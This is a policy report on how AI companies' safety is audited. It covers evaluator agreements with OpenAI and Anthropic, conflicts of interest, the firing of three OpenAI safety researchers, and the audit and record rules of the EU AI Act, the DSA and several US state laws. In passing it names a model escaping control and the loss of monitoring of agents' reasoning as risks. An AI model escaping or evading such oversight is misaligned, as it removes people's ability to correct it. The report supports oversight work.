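Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the most detailed and could serve as a starting point for audits of harmful outputs. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They can consult code, training data, records of training runs and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. The company can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It can also redact evidence, though not simply because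 a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for two weeks in March, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a log that showed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal. The rule protects readers from rumours, but it makes good company logs even more important, because a poorly recorded failure could stay out of the report.

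Critics argue that these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

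Internal messages could show an auditor that staff knew about a failure months before anyone recorded it. They also contain personal matters and plans unrelated to safety. A reasonable compromise would be to let the auditor search messages about named safeguards and incidents, with an agreed way to challenge any that the company withholds.

### Who pays, and what else they sell

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, just as companies pay the accountants who audit their finances. But Accenture has also run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and another part of the firm promotes Anthropic's tools to large companies. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. According to NPR, the two companies didn't address the possible conflict of interest in their press releases, and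 Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's request for comment.

An evaluator's other business with an AI company could easily matter more to it than the evaluation fee. Suppose a firm earns $5 million a year from evaluating an AI company and $200 million from selling that company's products. If a critical report reduced those sales by 5%, the firm would lose $10 million, twice the fee. The evaluators might resist this pressure, and a large consulting firm can supply staff and experience that small nonprofits lack. But readers could not tell whether the pressure had affected the report. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would pay for their own work.

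Unpaid evaluators have incentives too. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. A company can end that access by not inviting METR back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Outside reviewers can face short deadlines. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. It got four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The shortfall is public because AEF-1 calls for evaluators to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest, which seems a good minimum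 for any audit.

Approval rights limit independence more directly. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR's informal understanding was that these teams would check only for confidential information, and METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary of an unpaid assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text.

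Companies have legitimate reasons for some of these controls. CNA cites a Reuters report that companies worry about embedded evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements. At one end, a few embedded evaluators have deep access, and at the other, many outside auditors have less access but more independence. Outside auditors seem more useful for auditing harmful outputs than for research on hidden goals, because few claims about harmful outputs require deep access to the model to check.

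### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees willing to explain things to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was that he had raised concerns about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property,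 which he denies.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their public letter. In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It also says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

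Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the three say they never received the details. The former employees feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Six weeks later OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, which counts against that prediction. Their other warning, that colleagues would become afraid to speak to outsiders, is harder to test and could be true even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals. An employee who doesn't know what they are allowed to share may decide it is safest to tell an auditor only what is in the documents.

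An audit contract can make that line clearer. It should list the subjects that staff may discuss with the auditor, give staff written permission in advance, and provide a confidential way to report a problem. If the company disciplines someone over contact with the auditor, the auditor should be free to disclose this and explain how it affected the audit.

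## What laws require companies to record and show

An audit contract binds only a company that signs it, and the outside reviews in the previous section took place because companies allowed them. Laws can require records and audits even from companies that don't want them. Five questions help compare these laws: which companies each law covers, which harms it concerns, which records companies must keep, who may see those records, and whether an independent auditor must give an opinion.

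As of December 2026, the EU, Illinois and California all have laws that require audits of some AI companies, but no stand-alone chatbot has yet been audited under them. Illinois auditors will examine how developers manage the risk of catastrophes, while the EU and California audits can cover harms such as bad advice to a teenager in distress.

### The EU's rules for capable models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document how they trained and tested them. The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has this risk. Article 55 requires these providers to carry out and document adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, protect their models from theft, and report serious incidents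 to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

The details are in a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, for example to public health, but they have a lot of discretion over which of these count as systemic. They must keep descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after releasing a model. The AI Office receives their risk framework and a report on each model, while the public may see only summaries.

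The Code also calls for independent evaluators to test each model, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find anyone qualified. These evaluators don't have to give an opinion on whether the company follows the Code, so their work isn't a compliance audit.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model without the company's invitation, and require access through an API or to the source code. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But to have experts investigate bad self-harm advice, the Commission would probably have to argue either that the company had broken a specific duty or that the problem was serious enough to be systemic.

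### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, covers everyday harms more directly. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT would join the services with the strictest duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is the first AI chatbot in this group, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function.

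The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies OpenAI, which will be in January 2027 according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks including illegal content, harm to minors and damage to users' physical and mental well-being. It must keep the documents behind each risk assessment for at least three years.

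Article 37 requires companies to pay for an outside audit every year. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. Under a separate regulation on audits, the company first describes its internal controls for each duty, analyses where they might fail, and explains the relevant algorithms. The auditor then tests the controls and reaches a conclusion on each duty with "reasonable assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence. A conclusion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

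The company has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. Within three months of receiving the audit report, it must publish the report along with its risk assessment, though it can remove confidential information.

The DSA requires a company's measures against these risks to be effective. An auditor could hardly judge whether measures against self-harm are effective without a violation rate and a sample of real conversations. The law doesn't prescribe either, so OpenAI and its auditor will have to agree on what to measure.

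They will also have to decide which conversations the audit covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, whose users are only a fraction of the total. If someone asks about an overdose and the model answers without searching the web, that conversation might be outside the audit. But the Commission calls ChatGPT as a whole a "hybrid service", which supports a broader reading. Until the Commission clarifies this, an audit report should give the number of conversations with and without a search, and state which ones the auditor examined.

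### Three states with similar laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

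The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

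From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the law's framework and disclosure rules, including whether the company followed its own framework. The auditor may see everything "reasonably necessary" for these checks, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can insist that the auditor work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying, which could make tests hard to reperform.

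The audit report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls in detail, explain the auditor's methods, and list conflicts of interest. The company must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The Act only requires the company to send state authorities a redacted copy, although National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* states that they receive full reports. The company must publish the redacted copy, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving the report.

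The Act doesn't list the underlying records an auditor should find. For instance, it has no rule on how long to keep red-team results or classifier decisions, so a company might have deleted its evidence for 2027 by the time an auditor arrives in 2028.

Sources disagree on whether New York's law requires an audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in New York or California law, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also describes the audit as going beyond what those two states require. New York amended its act after the governor signed it, so the single audit may come from an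 earlier version.

### Companion chatbots and registered auditors

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes customer service bots but could include general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, refer users at risk to crisis services, and publish details of the protocol. They must also take measures to keep sexually explicit material from users they know are minors.

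From July 2027, operators must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. The first report will cover 2026, so operators need counts from January of that year.

The number of referrals alone is weak evidence of safety. Suppose two chatbots each have 20,000 conversations in a year that call for a referral. One detects 90% of them and reports 18,000 referrals, and the other detects 30% and reports 6,000. The second chatbot missed 14,000 conversations, but its lower count could be mistaken for a sign that fewer of its users were in crisis. Only a random sample of the conversations without a referral would reveal the difference.

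SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, requires independent child safety audits for companion chatbot operators, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The earlier SB 243 doesn't require an audit. Of the US laws compared here, SB 1119 probably comes closest to requiring an audit of harmful outputs, although it is limited to minors.

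California also passed two laws about auditors. One of them, SB 813, creates a voluntary state credential for "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly doesn't require any company to undergo an audit, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that the laws make audits compulsory. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company had an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This could encourage companies to commission audits, but a critical audit might also help the person suing.

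California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only those on it may audit compliance with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Auditors can't review their own earlier work, or assign staff who were responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months. Each report must describe the audit's limits and the remedies for any deficiencies. An executive order of 18 September requires the state to open the register in 2027 and calls for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether to place verification organisations inside AI companies.

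### The laws and the White House accord compared

Unlike these laws, the accord that President Trump and six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor might face a case for deceiving consumers. The table shows the position in December 2026.

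| Rules and status | Who they cover | Harms | Records | Who can see them | Independent audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice; Commission can impose fines since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | Four named systemic risks, and others the provider identifies | Training and test documentation, risk framework, model reports, serious incidents; ten years for Code documentation | AI Office; public may get summaries | No; the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
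| EU DSA; ChatGPT's extra duties start around January 2027 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Illegal content; harm to minors, health, rights, elections and security | Risk assessments and supporting documents, for three years | Regulators and auditor; vetted researchers can request data; public gets redacted reports | Yes, every year |
| California SB 53; in force | Frontier developers, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk | Framework, model reports, incident reports; unredacted versions for five years | State gets incident reports; public gets redacted framework and model reports | No |
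| New York RAISE Act; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Much the same as SB 53 | State and public | Apparently not |
| Illinois SB 315; partly effective from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Much the same as SB 53, plus the audit report | Auditor sees unredacted documents; state and public get a redacted audit report | Yes, every year from 2028 |
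| California SB 243; in force, with annual reports from July 2027 | Companion chatbot operators | Suicide and self-harm; sexual content shown to minors | Safety protocol and yearly count of crisis referrals | State and public | No, but SB 1119 adds child safety audits |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405; signed, with registration compulsory from 2029 | AI auditors | Depends on the law behind the audit | Audit reports and supporting documents, for ten years | Audited company; state can investigate auditors | No |
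| White House accord; signed | Six companies | No legal definition | No legal minimum | No legal right of access | Promised, but not enforceable |

### Where everyday harms fall

If a chatbot gives an adult dangerous advice about self-harm and the person is seriously injured, the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois don't count this as a catastrophic risk. Even 36,000 such answers a week, the number in the earlier example of users in crisis, wouldn't qualify, because they would be separate incidents and self-harm advice isn't on the list of dangerous behaviour. An Illinois auditor could therefore find that a company had complied with the law without reading any conversations about self-harm.

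In the EU, the injury might count as a serious incident under the AI Act, whose definition includes serious harm to a person's health. The company would then have to report it to the AI Office if it learned of the injury and had reason to connect it to the model. The report would cover one case and would not show how often the model gives similar advice. Under the DSA, OpenAI would have to consider the general risk in its yearly assessment, which an auditor would examine.

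In California, SB 243 would require the operator of a companion chatbot to have a protocol for such conversations, and an injured user could sue if the operator had broken the law. SB 1119's child safety audits wouldn't cover this case because the user is an adult.

US law covers harassment even less well. If a chatbot helped someone write abusive messages to a colleague, neither SB 243 nor the frontier laws would normally require the company to record it. General consumer law might apply if the company had made false claims about its safeguards. Regulators can also demand records under their general powers. In September 2025, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. Regulators can use such orders to obtain internal data without an audit, but they have to decide to issue them.

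A large company could therefore end up with a framework for catastrophes, a DSA risk assessment and a count of crisis referrals, each written by a different team. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* warns that even the EU's two sets of duties don't fully match. Neither the frontier laws nor SB 243 expressly requires a log of each safeguard's decisions, but a company that keeps one could use it to support all three documents, and an auditor could check whether the three documents are consistent.

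### Objections to mandatory audits

Trade groups have opposed mandatory audits more than the leading AI companies have. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. OpenAI also supported California's two auditor laws and called for mandatory national safety requirements, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports.

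Cost is a weak objection for companies of this size. If a moderate audit costs $1 million, the lower end of the estimate by Brundage's group, that would be 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer that Illinois requires to be audited. The cost could matter much more to a small companion chatbot company in California, or to a nonprofit such as Wikipedia, which the DSA covers because of its number of users. Lawmakers could allow narrower audits for smaller companies.

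The Illinois penalties may be too low to make large companies take the audit seriously. A developer that does not have the audit done can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Under the DSA, fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue, which is $30 million for a company with revenue of $500 million.

Companies may also have to pay for several similar audits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, argued that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. Some provisions are meant to limit duplication. SB 813 requires the state to accept earlier audits that meet its criteria, as far as practicable, and Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law that has equivalent audit rules. But an audit of catastrophic risk can't replace one of child safety, so some companies will need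 both.

The box-ticking objection is harder to answer because Illinois auditors will check whether a company followed a framework it wrote, and many existing frameworks contain promises too vague to break. The law requires frameworks to address ten subjects, and a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish a justification. Having to justify changes may discourage a company from removing a strong promise, but it does little to improve a vague one. Auditors could be more useful if lawmakers required them to repeat some of the company's tests and trace a sample of failures to their fixes.

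People also disagree about whether there are enough qualified auditors. TechNet, a technology industry group, told Illinois lawmakers that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce similarly argued against AB 1405, warning that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust.

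Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state's House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. This seems plausible if they work together, because accountants know how to test records and controls and the specialists know how models fail. The law requires an auditor to have experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. Lawmakers delayed the law's main duties from 2027 to 2028, which gives firms time to hire and train staff.

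Waiting for complete standards before starting audits could take years, because auditors would have little practical experience to base them on. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that California's laws are a first step towards audit requirements. Audits could sensibly begin with checks that need few new standards, such as whether the safeguard logs are complete, and leave disputed judgments about acceptable risk until later.

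Critics object that companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, a group that supports AB 1405, compared AI audits to audited financial statements, which businesses rely on even though the audited company pays for the audit. But financial auditors have missed or tolerated major frauds, as at Enron, and the US responded by creating a public body to inspect auditors.

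The new laws contain some protections against this. Illinois forbids the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and both Illinois and SB 813 ban fees that depend on the result. The DSA bars auditors who sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, and one firm can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. AB 1405 bars auditors from negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. According to a summary of the bill published by CalMatters, auditors also can't retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. California can also remove an auditor from the register.

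None of these rules stops a company from choosing its own auditor. If a regulator assigned one from an approved list and the company paid a fixed fee, the auditor would have less reason to please the company. The regulator would need enough expertise to judge the auditors, though, and might face political pressure over its choices. The Commission could try this on a small scale by using its power under the AI Act to appoint its own experts and having them repeat part of an audit that a company commissioned.
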